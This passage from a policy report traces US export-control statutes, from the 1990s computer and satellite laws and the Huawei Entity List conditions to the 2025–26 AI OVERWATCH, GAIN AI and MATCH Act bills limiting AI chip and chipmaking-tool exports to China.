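The law proved much harder to repeal than to relax. In January 2001 Clinton said he was keeping the computer controls only because the NDAA required them, and he advised the next administration to seek repeal. The House rejected repeal in May 2003, 207 to 217. In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of countries that coordinate export controls, replaced MTOPS with a new measure. McLoughlin and Fergusson warned that the United States might need an act of Congress to do the same.

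ECRA repealed most of the old export statute around these provisions in 2018. The computer provisions are still printed in the U.S. Code, as a note under a repealed section, with the figure of 2,000 MTOPS unchanged. As recently as June 2017, President Trump signed a memorandum delegating the reports to the secretary of commerce.

The law was a nuisance for officials, but by then it probably did exporters little damage. In 2004, American companies sold China $780 million of computers and components, while license applications for computer equipment, software and technology came to $35 million that fiscal year. The power to raise the limit limited the damage, and it may also have kept the law in force, because few people had a pressing reason to seek repeal.

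### Satellites: a category with no way out

In 1998 two American satellite manufacturers, Loral and Hughes, faced allegations that they had passed on technology useful for missiles while launching satellites on Chinese rockets. Congress responded in the Strom Thurmond NDAA for fiscal 1999 (Public Law 105-261). Section 1513 moved all satellites and "related items", including fuel, test equipment and replacement parts, from Commerce's dual-use list to the US Munitions List, which covers weapons. The change took effect on March 15, 1999.

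Items on that list fall under the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which are much stricter than the EAR. A television broadcasting satellite now needed the same kind of license as a missile part, whether the buyer was in Britain or China. Section 1513 had no performance threshold, waiver or expiry date. The president could still approve individual sales but could no longer decide which satellites counted as weapons. Satellites became the only dual-use goods that a statute required the government to treat as munitions, according to the Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012).

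Congress also required the Defense Department to monitor launches abroad at the company's expense, except in NATO or other closely allied countries. The president could still waive the sanctions imposed after the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown for Chinese launches, but each waiver now needed a justification covering 13 subjects. These ranged from the number of American staff on site to the launch's likely effect on China's transition to a market economy.

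Writing the monitoring rules into statute made them both too broad and too narrow. The two departments gave an example from Russia, where American companies were working with Russian rocket engineers. The law required a company to guard a specially made table that had held a satellite, even after the satellite was on its rocket, but it didn't require anyone to monitor discussions about modifying a Russian engine for a new American launch vehicle. Defense officials could choose to monitor those discussions, but they couldn't bill the company for it.

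### How much business did the law cost?

American satellite makers lost a large part of the world market after 1999, though published estimates of the loss vary widely. The government's estimate comes from a 2007 study, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014) summarizes. Flight International reported an estimate from the Satellite Industry Association, a trade group. Via Satellite's *Experts See Export Controls Harming U.S. Sales* (2006) reported an estimate from CSIS, and Issue Number One (2012), a student news site, reported one from the main aerospace trade group.

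| Estimate by | What it covers | US share before | US share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | Satellite manufacturing revenue | 63% (1996–98) | 41% (2002–05) |
| Satellite Industry Association | Communications satellites | 75% (ten-year average) | 45% (2000) |
| CSIS | Commercial satellite manufacturing | 83% (average before 1999) | 50% (by 2006) |
| Aerospace trade group | All satellite sales | 75% (1995) | 25% (2005) |

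The 45% figure is less reliable than it looks because it rests on only 29 orders. Flight International counted 13 for American manufacturers in 2000 and 16 for European ones. If two of the European orders had gone to American companies, the American share would have been 52%. Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008) quoted the same association as putting that year's American share at 61%, presumably on a different measure. The BIS figures are probably the best of the four, because they cover revenue and average several years on each side of the change.

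A fall in market share after a law does not show that the law caused the fall. Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says* described an industry study that attributed the decline mainly to the export rules. CSIS thought the rules played a significant part but also pointed to excess manufacturing capacity. Via Satellite's *Recovering From ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011) noted that advances in technology and swings in demand made the rules' effect hard to measure. CSIS's *The Myth of ITAR-Free* notes that one prominent argument for ITAR's role rested on only two main pieces of evidence, the first being the fall in market share from 63% to 41%.

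Customers' choices are better evidence. ITAR applies to American parts even inside foreign products, so a European company that used a single controlled component needed US permission to sell the finished satellite elsewhere. European manufacturers began to advertise "ITAR-free" satellites. The French company Alcatel's market share rose from about 10% in 1998 to more than 20% in 2004. According to The Space Review, Chinese operators bought no satellites subject to US export rules after the change and placed more than six orders with European and Israeli suppliers instead.

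Congress intended some of that, since it wanted to keep American satellite technology away from China. The losses among friendly buyers were harder to defend. One American supplier told BIS that customers in allied countries would do everything possible to avoid ITAR, and that "we are the supplier of last choice."

Estimates of lost sales also differ. BIS's 2007 study attributed an average of $588 million a year in lost foreign sales to ITAR between 2003 and 2006, or about $6 billion over a decade at that rate. The aerospace trade group's figure for 1999 to 2009 was $21 billion, according to Breaking Defense. In BIS's later survey, 35% of the 995 organizations that used the export control system for space products reported losing sales to foreign competitors between 2009 and 2012 because of the controls. Their combined estimate was between $988 million and $2 billion.

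These figures come largely from companies that wanted looser rules. Some of the losses also came from confusion. One large company told BIS that it had turned down a Canadian order for satellite magnets because it found the rules hard to decipher, even though the customer said the parts weren't controlled. The law almost certainly cost American manufacturers a good deal of business, but nobody has worked out how much of the decline it caused.

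### Fifteen years to reverse it

By December 2000, some of the law's strongest supporters conceded that Congress might have gone too far, according to the Los Angeles Times (2000). But the president had no power to adjust the law, so nothing changed until a majority in Congress was ready to act. Lawmakers had little to gain from a vote that an opponent could describe as helping China.

In the NDAA for fiscal 2010, Congress asked the Defense and State departments what would happen if it removed satellites from the munitions list. In their final report in April 2012, the departments concluded that communications satellites without classified parts, and less powerful imaging satellites, did not belong on the list. Foreign companies sold comparable products, so the strict rules put American manufacturers at a disadvantage while "providing no noticeable benefit to national security".

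The departments were asking for their authority back, which is a reason for some caution. But they acknowledged that a country with little experience in space could use the satellites for basic military communications or to build a satellite jammer, and they recommended moving the satellites to Commerce's list only with adequate controls there.

Congress agreed and repealed the 1999 transfer in section 1261 of the NDAA for fiscal 2013, which President Obama signed on January 2, 2013, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Law Clears Way for Satellites to be Removed from U.S. Munitions List*. The law let the president move a type of satellite to the dual-use list after determining that this served national security and notifying Congress. SpaceNews reported that an effective ban on satellite exports to China, North Korea and state sponsors of terrorism stayed in place.

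The 2013 law was better targeted than the 1998 one, which had set controls on satellite exports to every country in order to deal with China. In 2013 Congress fixed the rules only for China and a few other countries, and otherwise let officials decide how to control satellites. Allied customers regained easier access, but China did not.

The rules for exporters changed only after the State Department (2014) revised its control list. It published the revision in May 2014, and most of it took effect on November 10, almost two years after Obama signed the repeal. By then, satellites had been under the original statute, or the regulations that remained after its repeal, for more than fifteen years. A later recovery in sales would be a poor measure of the damage the statute had done, because European companies had designed American parts out of their products and had little reason to put them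 back.

### Huawei: a lock on the name

The third law concerned a company and did not depend on any technical measure. BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, citing alleged violations of US sanctions on Iran. Normally a committee of officials from several departments, with Commerce in the chair, can take a company off the list whenever it chooses. The NDAA for fiscal 2020 stopped it from doing so for Huawei until the secretary of commerce certified to Congress that four conditions were met. Mulligan and Linebaugh (2021), in *Huawei and U.S. Law*, another CRS report, list them:

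1. Huawei has resolved the charges that put it on the list.
2. It has resolved any other charges of violating US sanctions.
3. Regulations sufficiently restrict trade in items that would threaten the security of US telecommunications.
4. Commerce has reduced Huawei's other threats to national security as far as possible.

An earlier version, Representative Mike Gallagher's draft *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 116–19*, was stricter on the first point. It would have required the secretary to certify that neither Huawei nor its senior officers had violated US or UN sanctions in the previous five years. The final text, as quoted by Inside Defense, instead requires that Huawei has "sufficiently resolved or settled" the charges.

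That wording matters because the Justice Department can settle a case. The executive branch also writes the regulations in the third condition and judges whether it has met the fourth. A president who wanted to trade Huawei's release for something from Beijing could probably meet all four conditions without a vote in Congress, although doing so would take time and leave a signed certification that opponents could attack. Perhaps for this reason, the law firm Orrick wrote in *New Syria North Korea and Other Sanctions Provisions Enacted* (2019) that the provision "purports to restrict" the administration's discretion.

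The statute also did not limit BIS's power to license individual sales. BIS let Microsoft sell Huawei mass-market software, and in October 2020 officials reportedly told chip companies that they could expect licenses for products that did not support 5G mobile networks. A broader temporary license, which covered support for existing networks and handsets, ran from May 2019 until August 2020. Congress did require an annual report on licenses for sales to Huawei, so lawmakers could see how many BIS granted.

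BIS could tighten the restrictions just as freely, and it mostly did. At first, many American companies kept supplying Huawei legally from foreign subsidiaries, and Huawei had chips made abroad with American equipment. BIS closed much of this gap by widening the foreign direct product rule for Huawei in May 2020 and again in August. The August rule also added more of the company's foreign affiliates to the list and ended the temporary license (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2020). These changes needed no new legislation, and they affected Huawei's chip supply far more than the conditions on removal did.

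Huawei was still on the list in February 2021, fourteen months after the conditions took effect. This was an easy test of the conditions, because the administration was adding Huawei affiliates at the time and was not trying to remove the company. The statute would matter most in trade talks like those that produced the H20 and H200 licenses, when an administration is looking for something to offer.

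The law forbids the secretary to remove Huawei or its affiliates from the list, but it does not fix how far the restrictions extend to companies not named there. When BIS suspended the affiliates rule in November 2025, selling to Huawei subsidiaries that BIS had not listed by name became easier, and the 2019 conditions probably gave Congress no say in the suspension.

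## The AI OVERWATCH Act: chip limits in statute and notice to Congress

The AI OVERWATCH Act would write limits on AI chip exports into statute and make BIS notify Congress before it licenses such chips for China. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it in December 2025, ten days after Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced a stricter Senate version in April 2026 with Elizabeth Warren and four other senators. Banks and Warren had tried a different approach the year before with the GAIN AI Act, which did not become law.

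### The GAIN AI Act and its removal

GAIN AI would have put American buyers of advanced chips ahead of foreign ones. Under the text in the Congressional Record (2025), a company would have needed a license to export advanced chips to any country outside three groups that the EAR treat more favorably. According to Mondaq, the license application had to include a "Certification of Priority for United States Customers".

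Senator Roger Wicker, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, proposed adding GAIN AI to the fiscal 2026 NDAA on September 4, 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Key Senator Eyes Adding Export Control, Sanctions Provisions to NDAA* (2025). The Senate passed the whole defense bill on October 9 by 77 to 20. GAIN AI was in a package of amendments that leaders considered noncontroversial, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). So the vote is poor evidence of how many senators would have backed GAIN AI alone.

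The White House and Nvidia lobbied against the measure, and negotiators left it out of the final act. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, Banks accused Nvidia of spending $5 million and hiring dozens of lobbyists to defeat it, Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported. Jensen Huang had told reporters at the Capitol a year earlier that the bill was "detrimental" to the United States. When Banks reminded him of the remark, Huang did not recall it. He told the senators that the highest-end chips should go to American companies.

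Some of GAIN AI survived as regulation. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) credits the bill with the core principles of the January 2026 H200 rule, which makes exporters certify that sales to China will not delay American orders. But BIS can drop that condition by publishing another rule, a problem Banks's next bill was meant to fix.

### Three versions of the bill

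The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), H.R. 6875, would give Congress a special procedure for blocking individual licenses. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), S. 4456, has no such procedure but would ban the most powerful chips outright. In July 2026 Banks got a third version into a package of amendments to the Senate's fiscal 2027 NDAA. The last column below follows his office's summary of that version, except for the remote-access entry, which comes from Eastland's account of the bill in December.

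| Provision | H.R. 6875 | S. 4456 | NDAA version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on the most powerful chips | None | Yes, with no expiry date | Yes, for 18 months |
| Licenses for other advanced chips | Required; no blanket approvals | Required; no blanket approvals | Required; no blanket approvals |
| Notice to Congress | 30 days before approval | 30 days, or 60 in summer | Certification before approval |
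| Special procedure to block a license | Joint resolution | None | None listed |
| Existing licenses | End on enactment | End on enactment | Not listed |
| Temporary halt to all new licenses | Until 14 days after a strategy reaches Congress | Same | Strategy required; halt not listed |
| Earliest change to the definition of a covered chip | 18 months after the strategy | 24 months after the strategy | Not listed |
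| Exemption for trusted US companies | Yes | Yes, for fewer destinations | Not listed |
| Chinese use of overseas data centers | No direct limit | No direct limit | Provisions to prevent it |

Both bills list China, including Hong Kong and Macau, along with Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and neither lets an official remove China. H.R. 6875 also lists Venezuela "under the regime of Nicolas Maduro Moros". S. 4456 instead lets the secretary of state add any other country that was in Country Group D:5 on January 1, 2026.

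The limits cover buyers located in a country of concern, as well as buyers elsewhere if they or their ultimate parents are headquartered in one. BIS already applies this principle to chips by regulation, and the bills would stop BIS from dropping it.

Mast moved toward the Senate's position in June 2026, when he proposed adding the bill to the House NDAA. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) shares S. 4456's ban on powerful chips and most of its other wording, but would still let Congress block licenses by joint resolution.

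### Which chips need a license and which can't get one

S. 4456 has two classes of chip. BIS could license a "covered" chip for China after notifying Congress, but would have to refuse every application for a "restricted" one. Apart from chips already in the relevant EAR categories, and close equivalents, a chip is covered if it meets any of these tests:

- TPP of 4,800 or more
- TPP of 2,400 or more and a performance density of at least 1.6
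- TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 3.2
- memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second or more, interconnect bandwidth (the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips) of 1,100 or more, or a total of 1,700 or more for the two

A covered chip is also restricted if it meets any of these:

- TPP of 21,000 or more
- TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 21
- it first went on the market after January 1, 2026, and meets any of the first three tests for a covered chip

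Chips that companies neither design nor market for data centers fall outside both classes. So do ordinary central processors.

The table applies the tests to four chips, using the B200 for the Blackwell generation. TPP is the manufacturer's published 8-bit speed, without sparsity, multiplied by eight.

| Chip | Speed at 8 bits (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Class under S. 4456 |
|---|---|---|---|
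| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | Covered |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | Covered |
| AMD MI325X | 2,614.9 | 20,919 | Covered |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | Restricted |

The H20 narrowly misses all three processing tests. Its TPP of 2,368 is just below the 2,400 threshold, and its density on an 814 mm² die is 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9, below 3.2. It meets the memory test because its bandwidth of about 4,000 gigabytes per second is nearly three times the limit. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) described the House bill, which has the same four tests, as covering everything from the H20 up.

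The H200 is covered on TPP alone. It has the same die area as the H20, so its density is 15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4, just under the restricted limit of 21. The MI325X clears the power limit by only 81 points, or 0.4%. Its density depends on which dies officials count. AMD builds the chip from eight computing dies and four larger ones that handle memory and communication. By published estimates, the twelve total roughly 2,400 mm², for a density of about 9. The computing dies alone total about 920 mm², which would give a density near 23 and put the chip in the restricted class. The EAR formula counts every logic die made with modern transistors, so the correct density is probably about 9.

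TPP alone is enough to restrict the B200. The density test covers smaller chips. If Nvidia offered China a chip with half the B200's processing power, its TPP of 18,000 would be under the 21,000 limit, but on an 800 mm² die its density would be 22.5, and BIS would still have to refuse it.

The date test is the strictest. It would restrict a data center chip with a TPP of 5,000 that first went on sale in February 2026, but not the H200, which has more than three times that TPP. This would stop companies from designing new chips to fall just under a performance limit. It would also limit China to 2025 technology, so the best chip it could legally buy would become more outdated every year. The bill does not define "first marketed for sale", so companies and BIS could disagree about whether a renamed or slightly altered H200 counts as a new chip.

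### From application to approval

Under both bills, every existing license to send covered chips to China or another country of concern would end on the day the bill became law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that, according to licensing records Mast released, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11, 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s, so ending the licenses would disrupt less business than it would have in the spring. A new owner in Hong Kong might also need a license for the H200s reported to be waiting there, because both bills treat Hong Kong as part of China and control transfers within a country.

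BIS would then have to deny every new application until 14 days after the secretary of commerce sent Congress a strategy, which S. 4456 calls an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy." The bill gives BIS one business day to issue each denial. The strategy must assess, among other things, how many chips China can make and whether access to American chips would lead it to reduce its own production. The second assessment would directly test David Sacks's argument for selling to China.

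Neither bill sets a deadline for the strategy, so the executive branch would decide how long the halt lasted. An administration could write the strategy in a few weeks to resume sales quickly, or leave it unfinished to block all sales.

After the halt, BIS could approve a covered chip only after sending the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees the application and its analysis. S. 4456 would also give them the proposed license. The package must identify the buyer, the quantity and every license condition, and BIS must certify that:

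- enforceable safeguards ensure that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support a country of concern's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, even indirectly
- the sale will not harm the US defense industrial base, including the supply of chips to American buyers
- it will not reduce the US lead in total installed computing power
- it will not harm national security

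H.R. 6875 has no separate certification on national security, but it is stricter on supply. BIS would have to certify that the supply of major components, such as high-bandwidth memory, could meet all American demand. In a tight market, this requirement could stop all sales to China.

Taken literally, the first certification would be very hard to make for China's largest technology companies. Tencent and Alibaba are on the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies. BIS would also have to explain how the license dealt with Chinese laws that oblige companies to help the security services. But the officials who want to approve a sale would also certify it. When GAO found that President Clinton's first report on computer exports fell short of what Congress had required, the higher limit took effect anyway. Both bills would place the new section inside ECRA, so ECRA's exemption from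 the usual rules on court review would probably protect a weak certification from challenge.

The certifications in the NDAA version seem easier to meet. According to Banks's summary, Commerce would have to certify that exports will not undermine US supply, divert factory capacity, break existing rules on users and uses, or give unauthorized parties remote access. Exporters already have to certify most of this to BIS under the H200 rule.

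Even a weak certification would give Congress information earlier. Mast published the approval figures on November 19, 2026, six months after the date they describe. Under his bill, the committees would have seen the Tencent application at least 30 days before BIS approved it. They would also have seen the license conditions, which became controversial in December. Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told lawmakers that the company had collected edits to the proposed H200 conditions from Alibaba and ByteDance and passed their position to US agencies, according to a committee summary quoted in Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). Commerce replied that discussing conditions with applicants is longstanding practice and that the final conditions protected national security. It is unclear whether officials adopted any of the edits.

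The committees could probably handle the workload. Lau and colleagues, citing the New York Times, write that Commerce approved about two dozen Chinese companies as H200 buyers or server assemblers. By comparison, the 1997 computer law produced 938 notices in less than two years.

### How long the limits would last

H.R. 6875 and S. 4456 have no expiry date and no presidential waiver, but both eventually let BIS change the definition of a covered chip. Under H.R. 6875, BIS could do so 18 months after the strategy, with a majority vote of the Operating Committee, which includes Commerce, Defense, State and Energy.

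S. 4456 makes BIS wait 24 months and applies the same procedure to restricted chips. BIS must also find that the change would not harm national security, consult the two committees, and update the strategy at least 30 days before the change takes effect. The committee's chair normally decides, so requiring a majority is a real constraint, though it would not stop a determined president, who can direct all four departments.

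The waiting period starts only when the strategy reaches Congress, so a late strategy would delay the first change. After that, BIS could raise the limits without a vote in Congress. The 1997 computer law was similar, except that Clinton could report a higher limit whenever he chose. If chips improved as quickly as processors did then, the best ones would be about twice as fast by the time BIS could first revise the definitions in S. 4456.

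BIS could still tighten controls despite the waiting period, because it would keep its ordinary ECRA powers. It could require licenses for weaker chips or refuse applications for covered ones. The statute would set a minimum level of restriction. Diplomats could still offer licenses for the H200 as part of a bargain with Beijing, but they could not offer Blackwell chips.

Accounts conflict on how long the NDAA version bans those chips. Banks's July summary refers to 18 months. A news item reposted in *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reported that sponsors had cut the ban from two years. In December, Eastland gave the length as "at least 18 months", while Lau and colleagues described the revised text as a permanent ban.

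These accounts could be reconciled if negotiators shortened the waiting period in S. 4456. The bill's ban has no end date, and its only two-year period is the wait before BIS can change the definitions. If that wait were cut to 18 months, the ban would still have no end date, but BIS could loosen it sooner. The 18 months could instead be a sunset, in which case the ban would lapse automatically unless supporters passed a new law, rather than staying in place until officials decided to relax it and explained why. If Trump signed the bill in late December 2026 and the 18 months began then, either limit would run out in late June 2028, while he was still in office.

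### Trusted companies and remote access

The bills would also loosen one set of controls. American companies that BIS designated as "trusted" could send covered chips to their own data centers in most countries without the usual licenses, as long as they or their subsidiaries kept ownership and control of the chips. A trusted company would have to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. Investors from countries of concern could own no more than 10% of the company, and it would need yearly audits or attestations. S. 4456 would also require robust checks on customers.

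H.R. 6875 allows these shipments to any country it does not name as a country of concern. S. 4456 excludes all of Country Group D:5, as well as Hong Kong and Macau. Both bills direct BIS to consider extending the exemption to allies. This could be valuable to the big American cloud companies, since it would replace individual applications with a single designation. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026) presents it as a way to keep allies on American AI systems.

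Both bills as introduced deal with remote access mainly through the security standards for trusted companies. Neither directly forbids a Chinese company to rent chips in someone else's data center abroad. The NDAA version goes further, with provisions to prevent Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in overseas data centers. Eastland reports that Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, backed that language. An explicit ban in statute would give limits like those in BIS's November 2026 rule a firmer legal basis.

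The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce require licenses for remote access to controlled equipment if it found that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to Kasanmascheff, in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Aaron Bartnick of Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy has explained that this power could cover the rental of computing, whereas BIS currently regulates the chips in the data center.

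The act would therefore give the executive branch more discretion. BIS could restrict rentals, license them or leave them alone, and could change its policy later. This flexibility suits bargaining with Beijing better than a fixed ban would, but it would not have forced BIS to act while the rental market was growing. The act is not among the three chip measures that negotiators cleared for the NDAA in December.

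### What arms sales show about congressional review

Mast modeled the House bill's review procedure on the one for arms sales. For most large weapons sales, the president must notify Congress 30 days before going ahead, or 15 days for close allies, and Congress can pass a resolution to stop the sale.

Congress originally gave itself a stronger power. Under the arms export law of the 1970s, the two chambers could block a sale by a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president. The Supreme Court undermined that procedure in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Immigration officials had suspended Jagdish Chadha's deportation, and the House overturned their decision under a statute that let either chamber do so alone. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only if both chambers pass a measure and present it to the president. A concurrent resolution against an arms sale fails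 the second requirement, so in 1986 Congress replaced it with a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

Since then, no such resolution has become law. Congress came closest in 1986, when the Senate voted 73 to 22 and the House 356 to 62 to reject President Reagan's plan to sell missiles to Saudi Arabia. Reagan vetoed the resolution and took shoulder-fired Stinger missiles out of the package. The Senate's vote to override him, 66 to 34, fell one short of the necessary two-thirds. In 2019 Congress passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Trump vetoed all three, and no override attempt got more than 46 votes in the Senate.

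Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* therefore overstates the power Congress would have. The president would hold the veto, and Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override it. From January 2027, Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 House members, so with every member voting they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans to override a veto.

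The timetable in H.R. 6875 is harder still, because Congress must enact its resolution within 30 days of receiving the certification. The Constitution gives the president ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a measure. If the president took all ten, the two chambers would have less than three weeks to agree on identical text and no time to override a veto before the deadline. Congress could still pass an ordinary law against the sale later, but the chips might already be in China.

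H.R. 6875 borrows the Senate's fast-track rules for arms sales, which help supporters force a vote. In the House, the resolution gets priority only after a committee has reported it, so a chair who opposes it could stop it. Mast's June version dropped both the Senate and House provisions. It also limited the details in a resolution to the buyer and the chips' quantity and technical specifications, presumably to protect other business information in the application. Without a fast track, the joint resolution adds almost nothing to the power Congress already has, so its absence from S. 4456 matters less than it first appears.

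Notice has given Congress more influence over arms sales than the votes suggest. Administrations usually consult committee leaders informally before sending a formal notice, and often delay a sale when one of them objects. Reagan changed his Saudi package even though he won the vote. A similar custom could develop for chip licenses, particularly if BIS wanted committee leaders' goodwill on its budget or on other bills. S. 4456 would also protect Congress's chance to respond by setting a 60-day period for notices sent between July 10 and September 7, so that BIS couldn't use up the review period during the summer break.

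### Objections and replies

The White House resisted the House bill early on. Sacks was among those who pushed back before the January committee vote, according to Reuters' *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* (2026). But the administration had not taken a public position on the chip bills by mid-July, according to the news item Banks reposted.

Trump would find it awkward to oppose the ban itself, because he has repeatedly supported keeping Blackwell chips and their successors from China. Banks accordingly presents the bill as a way to "reinforce President Trump's policy". The group FDD Action (2026) likewise endorsed S. 4456 as codifying Trump's own prohibition.

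Even if the bill only repeats current policy, the administration's reversals on the H20 and the H200 are a good reason for Congress to pass it. A statute would prevent a similar reversal on Blackwell, at least for a time. It would also take away a concession that US negotiators could offer Beijing, which might value Blackwell much more than the H20.

A former congressman who voted for the 1998 satellite law makes the industry's broader case in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). He now thinks that law encouraged foreign companies to build satellites without American parts, and he fears the chip bills will do the same for AI. He argues that sales abroad pay for research at American companies and that a customer who has invested in a Chinese system is hard to win back. He points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than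 300,000 a year earlier.

The comparison with satellites is only partly convincing as an objection to AI OVERWATCH. The 1998 law did much of its damage by driving away allied customers, whereas AI OVERWATCH's restrictions cover sales to only a few adversaries, and the bill makes it easier for trusted American companies to build data centers in other countries. The comparison is stronger on rigidity, although BIS could eventually update the bill's chip limits without waiting for Congress.

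Huawei's growth is also weak evidence that American controls helped it, because for much of that period Beijing discouraged purchases that Washington allowed. The numbers are equally consistent with the Chinese government protecting its own chipmakers whatever the United States does. If so, a ban would help Huawei less than critics fear, and allowing more sales would do less to slow it.

Nvidia would lose little immediately, since Eastland reports that the company has told investors to expect no revenue from China. The larger loss would be the chance to sell Blackwell chips there later, which is hard to estimate because neither government currently allows a normal market.

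Mast argues that the buyers themselves are the danger. After the January vote, he accused companies like Nvidia of seeking to sell "millions" of chips to "Chinese military companies like Alibaba and Tencent". The approvals made public so far cover fewer than a million chips, and being on the Defense Department's list does not prove that a company will give its chips to the army. But Reuters reported in November that a Chinese university with close ties to the military had bought H200s despite being on a US export blacklist. Cases like that make it harder for BIS to certify that its safeguards work.

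FDD Action also repeats the argument for GAIN AI, that American companies should not have to wait behind Chinese customers for scarce chips. The supply certification addresses that problem more flexibly than GAIN AI because BIS would assess the market as a whole, and exporters would not each have to file a statement that American customers had priority.

### How the chip bills reached the final defense act

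The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved AI OVERWATCH by 42 to 2 on January 21, 2026. It later approved versions of the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking tools, and the Chip Security Act, which covers tracking chips. All three had support from both parties in committee, but sponsors still needed a bill certain to get a floor vote.

Wicker's committee sent its fiscal 2027 defense bill, the U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), to the full chamber on June 15. By mid-July the committee's leaders had added all three chip bills to the manager's amendment, a package of changes they usually support. Senate Democrats then voted against opening debate because they objected to the war with Iran and the bill's cost, not to the chip provisions. Warren was one of the provisions' main supporters.

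The House passed its own defense bill that month by 216 to 212, Williams (2026) reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*. The bill contained no comparable chip limits, despite Mast's proposed amendment. Kasanmascheff wrote that on November 23 the chip ban was still only a proposed amendment in the Senate. It was formally in a weaker position than GAIN AI had been a year earlier, when the Senate had already passed that measure.

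By then, Democrats had won both chambers in the midterm elections, so Republicans who left the subject to the next Congress would have less control over the result. The Nvidia affair had also made chip sales to China a much bigger political issue. When Nvidia reinstated Huang on November 23, after Trump had lobbied its board, the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, cited the decision as a reason to act on chip exports.

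Lau and colleagues also think his return added momentum. House Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported adding chip restrictions to the final bill. The affair probably affected the timing more than the substance, since the committee had voted 42–2 nine months before the affair became public.

Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval on December 3, shortly before Huang testified to the committee. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills. People familiar with the talks told Eastland that the bills had changed little. This step mattered because the White House usually seeks its final changes while negotiators are merging the two defense bills, and GAIN AI had been dropped at that stage.

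On December 4, 2026, negotiators were preparing to release the final text, which was expected within days. Both chambers still had to vote on the whole defense act, and Trump had to sign it.

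## The MATCH Act: chipmaking tools and a deadline for allies

The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) would limit the machines China uses to make its own chips, whereas AI OVERWATCH would limit the chips it can buy. The MATCH Act would also give allied countries that build such machines a deadline to adopt the same limits. If an ally missed the deadline, BIS would have to apply US controls to that country's exports. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced the bill, H.R. 8170, on April 2, 2026. Senators Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, led the Senate companion, S. 4281.

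Chips give the buyer a fixed amount of computing power, but a chipmaking machine can produce more chips for years. The hardest of these machines to replace are lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. The best ones use extreme ultraviolet light. In 2019, under heavy US pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML, a Dutch company, from selling one to China for the first time. Chinese chipmakers turned to deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, especially the immersion type, which sharpens the image by passing the light through water. ASML and Japan's Nikon make these, and China has no equivalent ready for mass production. By exposing each wafer several times, Chinese engineers have used DUV machines to make advanced chips, including Huawei's Ascend AI chips, at a higher cost and with fewer usable chips per wafer. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over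 MATCH Act* (2026) reported that Chinese companies bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and that more than 300 are probably running in their factories.

### Which tools and which factories

As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) would bar certain tools from all of China and nearly all US-linked equipment from certain factories. The countrywide ban would exempt existing foreign-owned plants in China, such as those of South Korean memory makers.

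A tool is barred countrywide if officials find that no country of concern makes it in high volume with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. The bill also names some tools itself:

- all DUV immersion lithography machines, however old or imprecise
- cryogenic etch tools, which carve very deep, narrow holes at low temperatures
- tools that deposit cobalt
- tools for making through-silicon vias, the vertical connections between stacked chips

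Because the general test depends on what China can make, it should stay useful longer than a fixed number like the 2,000 MTOPS in the 1997 computer law. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) defines the test more precisely. A Chinese tool counts as comparable if chipmakers outside the countries of concern would be just as willing to use it, and volumes are sufficient if they could meet 75% of demand in the countries of concern. But the Senate bill applies the test as of the day of enactment, so later Chinese progress would not take a tool off the list.

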